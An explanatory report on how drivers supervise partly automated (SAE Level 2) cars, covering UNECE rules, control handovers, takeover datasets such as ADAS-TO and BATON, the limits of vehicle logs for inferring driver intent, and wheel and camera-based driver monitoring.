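# How drivers supervise partly automated cars, and why their behaviour is hard to observe

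## What partial automation asks of the driver

A partly automated car steers and controls its speed at the same time, while the driver watches the road, stays responsible for what the car does and must be ready to take over at any moment. Engineers call this partial automation. The Department for Transport's *Understanding Human Factors in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026), a British government review of 59 studies, gives Tesla's Autopilot, Ford's BlueCruise and General Motors' Super Cruise as examples. Partial automation does more than adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and keeps a gap to the car ahead but does not steer, and less than self-driving technology, which does all the driving for at least part of a journey.

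The driver of a partly automated car is responsible for all of the driving, even though the car does most of it. Whether this is safe depends on how well drivers supervise the car. Supervision is hard to study because it consists mostly of looking, judging and leaving the controls alone.

### One motorway trip

The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) sets vehicle rules that apply in the European Union and many other countries. Its *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) requires a car's driver assistance system to be off when the engine starts, whatever the driver chose last time. The driver must turn it on deliberately, typically by pressing a button. The system then becomes active only if the driver is in the seat with the belt fastened, the car can monitor the driver, the other safety systems work, and the car detects neither a fault nor conditions outside the system's limits.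 Otherwise it stays in stand-by, where it is on but sends no commands to the steering or the engine. A driver who presses the button and does not check the display could easily think the car is steering when it isn't.

Once active, the system keeps the car in its lane and at a distance from the vehicle ahead, up to a maximum speed that the driver can set. The driver has little to do with their hands and feet but still has to use judgement. They have to notice a lorry about to pull out, decide whether the car is responding properly, and step in if it is not. The driver's legal position is unchanged. In UNECE's wording, there is "no transfer in the driver's responsibility for control of the vehicle".

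Suppose a partly automated car reaches roadworks where old and new lane markings overlap. If the car detects that it is approaching one of the system's limits, it must inform the driver early enough to be useful. If it detects that it has already passed the limit, it must drop to stand-by and notify the driver immediately. The driver then brakes a little and steers through the cones. A driver who resumes steering, braking or accelerating after the automation was in control has performed a takeover.

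The car cannot detect some of its limits, so it gives no warning when it reaches them. UNECE allows this, provided that the manufacturer documents each of these limits and satisfies the approval authority that being unable to detect them does not make the system unsafe. At such a limit the system goes on steering, perhaps towards the wrong line of cones, and the driver has to notice the problem unprompted. Because drivers cannot count on a warning, they have to be watching already, rather than just be reachable if one comes.

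### Where it sits among the SAE levels

The usual vocabulary for driving automation comes from SAE International, an engineering standards body, which introduced its six levels in 2014. At Level 0 a person does all the driving. Systems that only warn the driver do not raise the level because, as SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) explains, they neither automate any of the driving nor change the driver's role in it. Level 1 is sustained help with either steering or speed, and Level 2, partial automation, is sustained help with both together. A Level 3 car handles the whole task in certain conditions but needs a person who is ready to intervene. Level 4 removes that need within a particular environment, and Level 5 removes it everywhere.

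The important division is between Levels 2 and 3. *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a handout from the American education campaign PAVE, reproduces SAE's public chart. According to the chart, users of Levels 0 to 2 are driving "even if your feet are off the pedals and you are not steering", while users of Level 3 and above are not driving when the automated features are on.

A level describes how driving tasks are divided between the driver and the system, but is a poor guide to how much the system can manage. SAE Update (2022), a magazine from the standards body, gave the typical setting for Level 2 as free-flowing traffic on interstate-type roads in fair weather. In November 2026 the German authorities approved a Mercedes-Benz system that is also Level 2. *Mercedes-Benz wins German approval for point-to-point assisted driving* (Ashby, 2026) reported that it also turns at junctions and pulls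 away at traffic lights in dense city traffic. Labels such as "Level 2+" and "Level 2++" have emerged to mark the difference, but they are not SAE levels, and the Department for Transport counts them as a source of confusion about what the driver must do.

### Driver control assistance systems

Regulators have a newer term, driver control assistance systems (DCAS), for a legal class of systems that UNECE places within SAE Level 2. UNECE defines them as hardware and software that can assist a driver with both steering and speed "on a sustained basis".

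The class adds conditions for approval. Among other things, the car must check that the driver is still involved, warn a driver who is not, and finally bring itself to a stop. The manufacturer must also not describe the system misleadingly. The class also lets the car do more, above all carry out manoeuvres such as lane changes. A driver can command a manoeuvre or confirm one that the car proposes. In the newest form, the system announces a manoeuvre and carries it out unless the driver objects.

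UNECE has widened this last permission in steps. The 2024 text left the paragraph on system-initiated manoeuvres empty. The amended version in UNECE's *Reglamento n.o 171 de las Naciones Unidas* (2025), in force since September 2025, allows them on motorways only, and only while the car has not suspended its requests for hands on the wheel. The driver must have enough time to reject the manoeuvre, and the system may not start one within seven seconds of telling the driver to look at the road. A further set of amendments, which UNECE member countries adopted in June 2026 according to UNECE's *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026), goes beyond both limits. ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) summarises the result as hands-off on motorways and hands-on on all other roads, city streets included. (ETSC, the European Transport Safety Council, campaigns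 for road safety and opposes the change.)

UNECE's *UN R171* (2026) records that in the January 2026 session, Norway's representative welcomed better driver monitoring but worried that hands-off driving and system-initiated manoeuvres might bring driver assistance too close to automated driving. China's representative asked whether anyone had evidence that the earlier rules were safe enough before extending them. The chair of the drafting group replied that each round of amendments added uses and was not meant to repair safety defects. This explains why the rules keep changing, but it does not provide the evidence China asked about. EU countries may vote on Tesla's supervised system as early as 15 December 2026, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026), and Reuters' *France to support authorisation of Tesla's assisted driving technology at EU level* (2026) reports that France plans to vote in favour.

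The move from confirming lane changes to objecting to them matters because a car that would have stayed in its lane when the driver was distracted will now change lanes. It also makes the driver harder to study, since the record of an unopposed lane change is the same whether the driver checked the mirror and agreed or never noticed the announcement. Most of the existing research predates these features, and the Department for Transport warns policymakers against relying too heavily on studies of ordinary Level 2 systems when judging the newer ones.

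### How control changes hands

Control can pass between driver and car in several ways, which differ in what stops and what restarts automatically. The table is based on the 2024 text of the UN regulation, and cars sold under other rules may behave differently.

| Change | What happens | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Driver switches on | A deliberate action, such as pressing a button | Active control if conditions allow, otherwise stand-by |
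| Driver switches off | Possible at any time | Support ends, and no other system may automatically take over continuous steering or speed control |
| Driver overrides with the brake | The driver brakes harder than the system | Speed control stops until the driver takes a separate action to resume it |
| Driver overrides with the accelerator | The driver accelerates harder than the system | Speed control gives way, then resumes by itself |
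| Driver overrides with the wheel | The driver steers, against a resistance of at most 50 newtons | The driver's steering has priority; the system may allow small corrections, for instance around a pothole |
| System hands back | The car detects a limit, a fault or a missing precondition | Support ends in a controllable way and the system goes to stand-by or off |

A switch-off is the moment the automation stops controlling the car, whether the driver or the system initiates it. Engineers often call this a disengagement, but that word can be confusing because UNECE uses "driver disengagement" for a driver whom the system judges unable to supervise and intervene safely. In a takeover, the driver takes control of some or all of the driving. The two often coincide, but not always. A driver who presses the accelerator to clear a junction takes over the speed for a few seconds without switching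 anything off, and the system may stop steering before the driver starts.

The system can also be partly engaged. After a driver brakes, the steering support may continue alone, and UNECE treats a system providing only one kind of control as having dropped temporarily to Level 1. Takeover counts will therefore depend on whether they include such cases.

### Why supervising is hard

"Ironies of Automation", a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, is the classic account of this problem, though it is mainly about industrial control rooms. Bainbridge argued that designers automate a process because they think human operators are unreliable, then leave those operators the tasks they could not work out how to automate, along with monitoring the machine and stepping in when it fails. Stepping in takes skill, which fades without use, and a current understanding of what the process is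 doing. Operators who have been watching rather than working the controls may have to build that understanding in a hurry and in unusual conditions, because that is when the machine fails. A very reliable machine makes this worse, since it gives operators almost no practice.

Watching is also difficult in itself. Bainbridge drew on laboratory research into vigilance, the ability to keep looking out for a rare signal. In the best-known experiments, from the 1940s, Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer tick round a blank dial and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more of the jumps after the first half hour.

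Bainbridge's argument about plant operators may not fully apply to drivers. Traffic gives drivers something to look at, trips are often short, and many drivers switch the system on and off as they go. Relief from constant steering might even leave a tired driver fresher. But a driver has only seconds to work out what has gone wrong, while a plant operator has training and may have minutes. The Department for Transport found lower attention and vigilance with Level 2 systems than in manual driving, but mixed results on workload and engagement. Bainbridge's argument gives good reason to expect trouble but doesn't establish how much. Frank Mütze, ETSC's automation specialist, goes much further, calling prolonged monitoring followed by a split-second intervention "a recipe for disaster".

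In its introduction to the 2024 rules, UNECE acknowledges that the better a system is, the more drivers will tend to trust it and the less closely they will supervise it over time, and that they may even mistake it for full automation. If that is right, drivers will not necessarily supervise a better car any better, so researchers have to find out what drivers actually do.

### Four things to know about a driver

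At the roadworks described earlier, steering switched from the car to the driver. An investigator might want to know four separate things about that change.

The easiest thing to observe is the control state, meaning which functions were active, and when and how they stopped. This information comes from the system log, the car's time-stamped record of its control states, pedal and steering inputs, speed and position.

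The log records the driver's bodily actions only when a hand or foot reaches a control. It includes a press on the brake, for example, but detecting a foot that hovers above the pedal takes a camera in the cabin. Sensors in the steering wheel can help track the hands.

No instrument in the car directly records attention, meaning what the driver is taking in. A camera facing the driver can estimate where the eyes point and divide the result into glances, which are continuous periods when the eyes stay on one area, such as the road or the centre screen. Attention has to be inferred from these glances. UNECE acknowledges that monitoring systems detect physical signs and cannot directly assess whether a driver's mind has wandered.

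The driver's reasons come last. They include why the driver acted or held back, and what he or she believed the car was about to do. Suppose three drivers brake at the same spot and leave identical entries in their logs. One distrusted the system near cones, another wanted the next exit, and the third had misread a message on the display. A researcher has to ask the drivers to tell these cases apart. Their self-reports, collected in surveys or interviews, are only as reliable as their memory and honesty.

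Researchers can gather several of these kinds of evidence at once, mainly through naturalistic driving studies, which record people driving as they ordinarily would, for days to years, in cars fitted with recording equipment. Fridman, Brown and colleagues (2017), in *MIT Advanced Vehicle Technology Study*, contrast these with on-road experiments, where a researcher sits in the car and tells the driver what to do and when. Their study had 122 drivers and 29 cars when the paper was written. It combined data from the cars' internal networks, satellite positioning, and video of the driver's face, the cabin and the road ahead with questionnaires and interviews about trust and how drivers thought the systems worked.

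Fridman and colleagues at MIT also set out to analyse entire trips, including when and where drivers turned the automation on, how long they left it on, and where they looked while it was on. Earlier naturalistic studies had concentrated on the moments around crashes and near-crashes, which are easy to find by looking for sudden braking, and had left most of the footage unexamined. When a driver is supervising automation, the uneventful hours matter as much, because a lapse of attention then may have no consequence and not show up in the log.

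## What the car's log records and why it does not explain the driver

A car's control units exchange messages over an internal network, usually a controller area network (CAN). The brake unit broadcasts the pedal's position many times a second, the steering unit broadcasts the angle of the wheel, and the driver assistance system broadcasts whether it is active. A recorder plugged into the network collects all these messages without the driver doing anything. Much of the recent research on partial automation relies on logs made this way.

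### From network messages to a table of events

A raw CAN message contains an identification number and a few unlabelled bytes. To read it, a researcher needs a definition file for that model of car, which might state that two bytes in message 180 give the speed in hundredths of a kilometre per hour. For *BATON*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) decoded the messages of 108 car models with definitions that comma.ai, an American maker of add-on driver assistance devices, publishes openly.

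Next, the researcher uses time stamps to line up the data on a single timeline, because each source records at a different rate. Pedal signals may arrive a hundred times a second, video frames twenty times and satellite positions ten times.

Researchers must also define when the automation is "on". In BATON it is on if the car is controlling its steering, its speed or both. Raw signals can flicker, so Wang and colleagues accepted a state only once it had lasted a second, dropped automated episodes shorter than two seconds and merged neighbouring episodes in the same state. In the 162 hours of driving they analysed, these rules removed about a fifth of the recorded changes from on to off, reducing the count from 2,224 to 1,793.

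BATON's rule counts the system as on while either function is active, so it registers no switch-off when a driver brakes and only the speed control stops. A rule that required both functions to be active would register one.

Finally, the researcher divides the record into a table of trips and a table of events, and adds the driving context. BATON replaces each position with the type of road, the speed limit, the number of lanes and how close the car is to junctions and slip roads. The finished event table has no column for the driver's reason, so a row might read: 08:31:40, switch-off, 104 km/h, brake pressed first, motorway, 900 metres before an exit.

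### How much does a driver use the system?

Even a perfect table gives no single answer to this question. Take an invented driver who makes 20 trips in a month.

| Type of trip | Trips | Distance per trip | Time per trip | System on, per trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local errands | 18 | 5 km | 10 min | Never |
| Long motorway journeys | 2 | 200 km | 140 min | 180 km, 108 min |

The driver used the system on 2 of 20 trips (10%) that month, but it was on for 216 of 460 minutes of driving (47%) and 360 of 490 kilometres (73%). Researchers will probably classify this driver as a non-user if they count trips, but as a heavy user if they count distance.

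The measures can also rank two drivers in opposite orders. Someone who uses the system for one minute of every 20-minute commute scores 100% by trips and 5% by time. Distance and time are better measures of exposure, meaning how much driving happens under supervision, while trips are better for studying habits because each one is a new chance to use the system.

None of the three measures accounts for how much opportunity drivers had to use the system. If the first driver's 360 automated kilometres were their only motorway driving that month, they used the system everywhere it was likely to work well. Checking this requires a map and a judgement about where the system would have been available.

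The figures also depend on what counts as "on". In BATON's 162 hours, some form of assistance was active 54.8% of the time, but steering and speed control were active together only 38.5% of the time.

Car makers have often had less data than this. Orlovska, Wickman and Söderberg (2020), in *The Use of Vehicle Data in ADAS Development, Verification and Follow-up*, interviewed five people who developed or marketed driver assistance at Volvo Cars, between November 2018 and January 2019. The data built into every customer's car came from counters without time stamps, which gave only the number of activations and the total time in use. The company had decided what to record a couple of years before production began. "It is mainly to see if they have used it or not," one interviewee said. Such counters cannot distinguish a long-distance driver from a commuter, or show what the road was like when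 either of them switched the assistance off. Newer connected cars may record far more, but analysts can still use only what engineers chose to log years earlier.

### The takeover datasets of 2026

Until recently, researchers who wanted detailed logs of partial automation mostly had to join a consortium or instrument their own cars. In 2026 a group at the University of South Florida released two large collections. *ADAS-TO* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) described the first in March, and *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) analysed an enlarged version of it. The second collection, BATON, shares no recordings with the first.

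| | ADAS-TO, March | ADAS-TO, enlarged | BATON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 327 | 364 | 173 |
| Material | 15,659 clips of 20 seconds | 16,446 clips of 20 seconds, from 2,585 drives | 781 drives, 204.9 hours |
| Events | Switch-offs | Switch-offs | 1,800 switch-ons and 1,793 switch-offs, in a 162-hour subset |
| Cameras | Road ahead | Road ahead | Road ahead and driver |

The ADAS-TO and BATON collections both come from comma.ai devices, which sit behind the windscreen, film the road and read the car's network. The devices run openpilot, an open-source driver assistance program that can either control the car or passively record while the manufacturer's system drives. The manufacturer's system is in use in about two-thirds of the ADAS-TO clips. But in BATON, 96% of switch-ons and switch-offs involve openpilot steering combined with the car's own adaptive cruise control.

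The papers use "takeover" for every change from on to off, even when the system switched itself off before the driver did anything, so "switch-off" would be more accurate. In ADAS-TO, the automation must have been on for at least a second before the change and off for at least a second after it. Each clip runs from ten seconds before the change to ten seconds after it.

Wang and colleagues sorted the March clips in two ways, first by which control the driver touched. They took the first input that appeared between 0.2 seconds before the switch-off and 0.5 seconds after it. The brake came first in 39.6% of clips, the steering wheel in 25.3% and the accelerator in 13.5%. In another 7.9%, several inputs appeared at once. The remaining 13.7% showed no input in that window, and the group labelled these "system". Drivers probably caused some of these switch-offs too, because a driver can cancel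 with a button or a stalk without touching a pedal or the wheel.

The second sorting used a series of rules to separate planned switch-offs (for a turn, a lane change or a red light) from forced ones, where the system had reached a limit or something outside threatened the car. The rules used the indicator, the steering and speed after the switch-off, and conditions before it, such as a sharp bend or faint lane markings. Four experts independently classified 500 clips, watching them alongside the signals. The rules agreed with the experts 84% of the time. Agreement was lower for switch-offs the rules classified as forced, almost a quarter of which the experts judged to be planned.

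Most of the disagreements were over borderline cases, such as a lane change that might have been a reaction to traffic. Wang and colleagues call these inherently ambiguous without direct observation of what the driver intended. The clips on which everyone agreed are uncertain for the same reason. The experts inferred a purpose from what the car did next, and nobody checked with the drivers, so the 84% measures only the program's agreement with the experts.

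Wang and Zhou added far more manual review for the enlarged version. When team members relabelled 325 clips without seeing the earlier labels, their labels matched the earlier ones 79.4% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.53, a moderate score on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. These labels described only the visible scene, which should be easier to judge than a motive.

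### What the logs show

Most switch-offs are undramatic. In the March clips, the car was typically 16 centimetres from the centre of its lane, and the median time to collision was 14.9 seconds when it was closing on a vehicle ahead. Time to collision is the gap divided by the closing speed, so a car 30 metres behind another and gaining 5 metres a second has 6 seconds. The group set apart 285 clips, just under 2%, in which the time to collision was below 3 seconds or the following gap was below 0.8 seconds. An AI model that interprets images found a usable visual warning, such as brake lights, at least three seconds beforehand in 59.3% of these clips. The warning was visible to a camera on the windscreen, but ADAS-TO has no camera facing the driver, so the clips don't show whether the driver saw it.

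Many of the switch-offs labelled in the enlarged version are part of ordinary driving. Of the 16,446 clips, about 25% involved a turn, 19% a stop for a light or sign and 16% a lane change. In these cases, the log and the video together give a fair idea of what the driver was about to do. Wang and Zhou excluded these and studied 6,206 switch-offs that happened during plain lane keeping or car following, where no manoeuvre explains the change.

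In 65.6% of the cases with braking or steering, the driver's input began before the system switched off, but the median lead was only 0.08 seconds. Most clips in the March release recorded signals every 0.1 seconds, so in many of these cases the recording must be barely precise enough to show which came first. The order also depends on how each car is designed to respond when the driver presses the brake. Wang and Zhou accept that input timing does not identify what started every switch-off.

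Their more useful finding is that the danger often kept growing after control passed to the driver. In 2,031 cases the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the automation stopped. In 78.5% of those, the time to collision fell lower in the following five seconds than at any point in the five before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off, because braking takes time to work. The data cannot show whether the car would have handled the situation if the driver had not intervened.

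Wang and Zhou also came close to modelling a motive. They used looming, the closing speed divided by the gap, to measure how fast the space ahead was disappearing. They fitted a braking model to what drivers did after switching off the automation, then ran it over the second before each moment to estimate what a human driver would have done instead. If a car is 40 metres behind another and closing at 4 metres a second, looming is 0.10 per second. If the modelled driver would have reduced it to 0.09 by that moment, the excess looming is 0.01. Each 0.01 of excess went with about 20% higher odds that the automation would turn off in the next quarter of a second.

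This fits a familiar experience, in which the car brakes later than the driver would and the driver becomes impatient or nervous. But prediction improved only slightly. A standard score of how well a model ranks dangerous moments above safe ones (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) rose from 0.756 to 0.765. Wang and Zhou also state that excess looming does not measure what any particular driver expected.

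BATON allows a harder test of whether the record can predict a switch-off before the driver acts. Wang and colleagues trained models on five-second stretches of driving to predict whether the automation would go off within the next three seconds. On their scale, perfect prediction scores 1 and guessing scores roughly the share of stretches that precede a switch-off. With the pedal and steering signals included, a model using simple statistics of the car's signals scored 0.479, against 0.120 for guessing. The group then withheld those signals and made every stretch end at least a second before the driver touched a control. The score dropped to 0.056, against 0.035 for guessing, because nearly all of the first model's success had come from detecting a foot already on the brake. Adding the driver's posture from the cabin camera raised the score only to 0.070, and a full minute of history did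 no better.

Drivers may still have reasons for switching the automation off. Some may decide within the last second, and others may respond to something the device did not record, such as a satnav instruction. The stricter test also included only 92 switch-offs. Still, the result is discouraging for anyone who hopes to infer drivers' intentions from vehicle signals.

Switching the automation on was somewhat easier to predict, with a best score of 0.335 against 0.148 for guessing. The simple model's score rose from 0.236 to 0.454 when its training data included earlier trips by the same drivers. When people switch the automation on seems to depend heavily on who they are and what they drive.

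### The case for logs

Drivers could not report most of what the car's log records. *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving* (Schwager, Grimm and colleagues, 2024) followed commuters using a Porsche speed-control system and counted an intervention every 1.7 minutes. By the evening a driver might remember two or three of them. The log has them all in order, timed to a fraction of a second and defined the same way for every driver. It also captures rare events. Finding a few hundred near-collisions, enough to study, took records of more than 15,000 switch-offs.

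A stronger argument is that reasons are overrated. People often explain their actions after the fact and may be wrong about what caused them. Some actions have no reason, and the Porsche drivers attributed 2.3% of their interventions to accident. A regulator who wants to know whether drivers brake in time can learn more from braking traces than from opinions about braking.

The argument is right for that kind of question, but it fails when someone wants to fix the problem, because the logs may be identical for problems that need different fixes. A driver might brake because the car follows lorries too closely, which requires a change to the software, or because they misread the display, which requires a change to the display.

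### A trigger or a reason?

Yang, Lenné and colleagues (2022) tried to infer causes from logs in *Modeling Driver-Automation Interaction using A Naturalistic Multimodal Driving Dataset*. They analysed 98 trips, about 97 hours of driving, by two people who used Tesla's Autopilot over three years of the MIT naturalistic study. They fitted Bayesian generalised linear models, which estimate how the probability of an outcome changes with each of several measurements. They concluded that turns of the steering wheel and changes of speed, even small ones, "cause Autopilot disengagement". Road type and experience were associated with how likely the drivers were to use the system, while speed and surrounding vehicles made little difference in steady driving.

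Autopilot stops steering when the driver turns the wheel firmly enough, so in one sense the turn caused it to stop. This is not very informative, because it leaves out the driver's reason for turning the wheel, which is whatever the driver was trying to achieve or avoid.

One way to distinguish a driver's reason for switching off Autopilot from the means is to imagine the situation without each. Suppose a driver switches it off by pulling the wheel towards an exit. If the driver had not pulled the wheel, he or she would have braked or used the stalk, and Autopilot would still have gone off. If there had been no exit, it would have stayed on. The exit therefore explains the switch-off, and the pull is only the means.

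The steering movement could also be the reason the driver switched Autopilot off, because Autopilot turns the wheel too. For example, the car might have twitched towards a lorry and alarmed the driver. The wheel's angle alone does not show whether the driver or Autopilot turned it. The force of the driver's hands on the wheel is a better clue, and ADAS-TO uses it to classify steering inputs.

*Takeover Context Matters* (Yang, McKerral and colleagues, 2023) reports a finding that could support this reading. In the ten seconds before Autopilot was switched off, the steering wheel had turned further in slow traffic than at motorway speed. The researchers inferred that drivers in slow traffic thought they could steer better themselves. That may be true, but steering wheels turn further at low speed in any car, and no one asked the drivers what they thought.

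The sample is also small. The 97 hours provide many observations, but of only two drivers. BATON's predictions of when drivers would switch the automation on improved so much with knowledge of the individual that two drivers' habits are weak evidence about drivers in general.

### One trace, several reasons

In the same paper, Yang and colleagues sorted 739 switch-offs from sixteen drivers, all men, by how the car moved in the ten seconds afterwards. In one group, easy to recognise for both Autopilot and Super Cruise, the car was travelling at speed and the driver slowed it sharply. This braking was a weak sign that the driver was leaving the motorway. Of the Autopilot cases in this group, 50.4% reached a slip road or minor road within a minute, compared with 39.8% of the gentle switch-offs, which had no strong braking. In the other Autopilot cases with sharp braking, drivers were mostly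 slowing for traffic ahead, or occasionally for something like a police car on the roadside.

Schwager and colleagues had concluded from earlier work that deducing drivers' reasons from vehicle data is difficult and ambiguous, so they had drivers speak their reasons into a phone after each intervention. Seventeen Porsche employees did this for a week of commuting, which gave 165 drives and 3,335 labelled interventions. The system they used controlled only speed (Level 1), and the interventions included changes to the set speed. Drivers used the same pedal for different reasons. They braked to give way, to stop at a red light, or because they wanted to go slower than the limit. They accelerated because the car was too slow in a bend or too sluggish in a queue. With each driver weighted equally, 53.7% of interventions reflected personal preference, 27.7% dealt with traffic the system was not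 built to handle, and 12.3% corrected a sensor or map error.

Bayes' rule makes the difficulty exact. It gives the probability of a reason once the analyst has seen a trace:

P(reason | trace) = P(trace | reason) × P(reason) / P(trace)

P(reason) is how common the reason is among all switch-offs, and P(trace | reason) is how often drivers with that reason produce that trace. P(trace) is the sum of P(trace | reason) × P(reason) over all possible reasons.

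Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of switch-offs on some stretch of motorway are for a planned exit, 30% come from discomfort with how the car is driving and 10% are responses to a hazard. Suppose also that drivers brake in an ordinary way 40% of the time, whatever their reason. If the log records ordinary braking, multiplying each share by 0.40 gives 0.24, 0.12 and 0.04, which add up to 0.40. Dividing each by 0.40 gives 60%, 30% and 10% again, so the analyst knows no more about the reason than before, even with an exact record of the braking.

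Hard braking is more informative, since people seldom brake hard for an exit they have planned.

| Reason | Share of all switch-offs | Chance of hard braking, given this reason | Product | Probability after seeing hard braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned exit | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 25% |
| Discomfort | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 25% |
| Hazard | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.06 | 50% |

In this example, hard braking is twelve times as likely in a hazard as before a planned exit. But because hazards are rare, a hard brake raises the probability of a hazard only to 50%, so an analyst who labels every hard brake a hazard response will be wrong half the time.

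The answer also depends on the starting shares. The 10% for hazards was generous, since fewer than 2% of the March ADAS-TO clips came near a collision by the group's own thresholds. If hazards make up 2% of switch-offs, exits 66% and discomfort 32%, the probability of a hazard given the same hard braking is about 16%.

Recording more signals helps explain a driver's action when those signals differ sharply between the possible reasons. An indicator, a slip road and a steady drop in speed together make a planned exit close to certain. This is why the rule-based sorting of turns and lane changes works as well as it does. Discomfort, mistrust and a misread display are much harder to tell apart, because all three can lead the driver to brake lightly in the same way.

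The formula also requires the starting shares and the chances of each trace, which cannot be estimated from a log that does not record reasons. Someone has to find out the reasons for at least a sample of switch-offs another way, which in practice means asking the drivers.

Tesla can collect logs from its customers' cars, but it also asks drivers why they intervened. In late April 2026 it updated FSD, its more capable supervised driving system, to keep the question on the screen after an intervention. According to Electrek, an electric-car news site, the question had previously disappeared after a few seconds, but now stayed until the driver picked an answer or recorded a voice note. Tesla North's *Tesla Refines FSD Intervention Screen with Slicker, Less Obtrusive Design* (2026) gives the wording as "Why did you intervene?", with the options Navigation, Preference, Discomfort and Critical.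 These are close to the three reasons in the worked example. The preset options do not always fit, and ArenaEV, another car news site, reports that drivers often choose one at random to get rid of the box.

### What never reaches the log

An event table records only things that happened, so a driver who considers switching on the assistance and decides against it produces no row. In BATON, 125 of the 565 drives analysed contain less than ten seconds of assistance. The drivers may have disliked the system or not thought of it, or the road may not have suited it, and the record is the same in each case.

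The log also doesn't show when a driver decides to leave the automation on. When a car cuts in, one driver may see it, judge that the system will cope and do nothing, while another does nothing because they are looking at a phone. This is the most important gap for a study of supervision, which consists largely of such decisions. ADAS-TO keeps only the twenty seconds around each switch-off, so its clips alone cannot show how often drivers leave the automation on in similar situations. Wang and Zhou say that working out the chance of a takeover would require continuous recordings.

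The car may have had no sensor for some of the relevant driving context. BATON has no record of the weather, and a log will not show a passenger's remark or a sore wrist. In the March ADAS-TO data, radar registered a vehicle ahead in about half the clips. In the rest, the road may have been clear or the radar may have missed something. Wang and Zhou reviewed 323 cases in which the car was closing rapidly on another. In 97 of them, the vehicle visible on video was missing from the logged data, appeared there late or did not match it. They could not tell which part of the car was at fault. A log can therefore leave the car's behaviour unexplained as well as the driver's.

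The log may not even identify who was driving. ADAS-TO counts each recording device's identification number as one driver. If a couple share a car, and one partner always uses the system while the other never does, they appear in the data as a single person who uses it about half the time, and an analyst might describe that person as undecided. Wang and colleagues state that each recording setup in BATON has one user, which removes the problem if the contributors kept to it.

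The drivers in these logs are also probably not typical. Many of the ADAS-TO drivers volunteered through online forums and user groups for driver assistance enthusiasts, and 84% of the drives with a known location took place in North America. People who fit an extra device to automate their car probably supervise it differently from people whose car came with the feature. They may be more skilled or more complacent, and BATON collects no ages or other personal details that would help to correct for the difference. Ten drivers supplied 40.4% of the March ADAS-TO clips, around 630 each, while the median driver supplied 15. If several of those ten favour the brake, the dataset's brake figure will partly reflect their habits.

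Other ways of collecting logs select different drivers. European privacy law requires customers' consent, which Orlovska and colleagues say greatly reduces the response. The employees who drive Volvo's specially instrumented cars know the systems far better than buyers do. Uploaded records also depend on the car being able to send them, which it may not be after a crash. The American road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), avoided relying on owners. For its *Naturalistic Study of Level 2 Driving Automation Functions*, researchers recruited 120 drivers and lent each of them one of ten instrumented cars for four weeks. This method reaches people who would never have bought the technology, but it records them in a borrowed car, during what may be their first month with the system.

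## How sensors watch hands and eyes, and what they miss

The system log cannot show whether a driver who does nothing is watching the road, so car makers and researchers also monitor the driver directly. Driver monitoring uses sensors and software to estimate whether the driver's hands are on the wheel and eyes are on the road. If the hands are off the wheel or the eyes are off the road for too long, the car issues an attention reminder, which is a message, sound or vibration that prompts the driver to hold the wheel or look up.

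### Force and touch on the wheel

The cheapest hand sensor is already in most cars. Electric power steering must respond to how hard the driver turns the wheel, so a sensor in the steering column measures how far a slim metal bar twists between the wheel and the steering gear. Software converts the twist into torque, or turning force. If the torque stays close to zero for several seconds, the software registers the driver's hands as off the wheel.

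On long straight roads, a driver can rest both hands on the wheel and apply almost no torque, so the torque sensor fails to detect them. The car then prompts the driver to hold the wheel, and drivers learn to respond with a small tug. A rough road may also twist the steering column's torsion bar slightly, so the car registers hands on the wheel when there are none.

Touch sensors detect a hand on the steering wheel by its electrical effect rather than by the force it applies. A conductive layer under the rim's covering holds a small electric charge, and a hand on the rim changes how much charge the layer can hold. Dividing the rim into separate zones can help distinguish one hand from two. But the sensor detects only contact, so it cannot distinguish a driver who is ready to steer from one who is resting a hand on the wheel while watching a film.

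Car makers have also inferred tiredness from the driving itself. *Driver Fatigue and Attention Monitoring*, from the British transport research company TRL, traces this approach to Volvo's Driver Alert, which used a forward-facing camera to follow changes in lane position. Many later systems looked for steering movements typical of fatigue, often taking account of journey time and time of day. These methods make sense when a person is steering, but when partial automation keeps the car in its lane, the car's movements may be the same whether the driver is drowsy or alert.

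### From an infrared image to "road" or "phone"

A camera facing the driver avoids that problem. It usually sits behind the steering wheel or near the mirror, next to small infrared lamps that let it work at night without dazzling anyone. The software finds the face in each image and marks points such as the corners of the eyes and the tip of the nose. It then calculates where the head is and which way it is turned from the spacing of these points.

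Next the software looks for the pupils and for the lamps' reflections on the surface of the eyes. It works out the direction of gaze from the position of the pupil relative to the reflection. It then extends that line into a three-dimensional model of the cabin and labels the gaze by where the line lands, such as "road", "mirror" or "centre screen". "Phone" is harder because a phone has no fixed place. The software has to recognise one in the image or guess from a lowered gaze and the position of a hand.

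Small errors in estimating gaze can change where the software records the driver as looking. If the dashboard is 75 centimetres from the driver's eyes, a 5-degree error shifts the estimated point of gaze by about 6.6 centimetres, which could be enough to confuse the bottom of the windscreen with the top of the instrument display. When the software cannot find the pupils, it may use the angle of the head instead, which works when a driver turns to a passenger but not when they lower only their eyes.

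Low sun can also wash out the image. In its release notes for a mid-2026 version of FSD, quoted in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v14.3.3 driver monitoring*, Tesla promises better gaze tracking and "higher accuracy in variable lighting conditions" but gives no figure for either.

Researchers publish accuracy figures, mostly for prototypes. In *Driver-Net*, Rezaei and Azarmi (2025) put three cameras in a real Jaguar inside the University of Leeds driving simulator, filming the driver from the front, from the side and over the shoulder. Their software tracked the driver's head angle, the positions of the body's joints and where the hands were relative to the wheel, then labelled the driver "ready" or "not ready" to take over. The best version was right 95.8% of the time.

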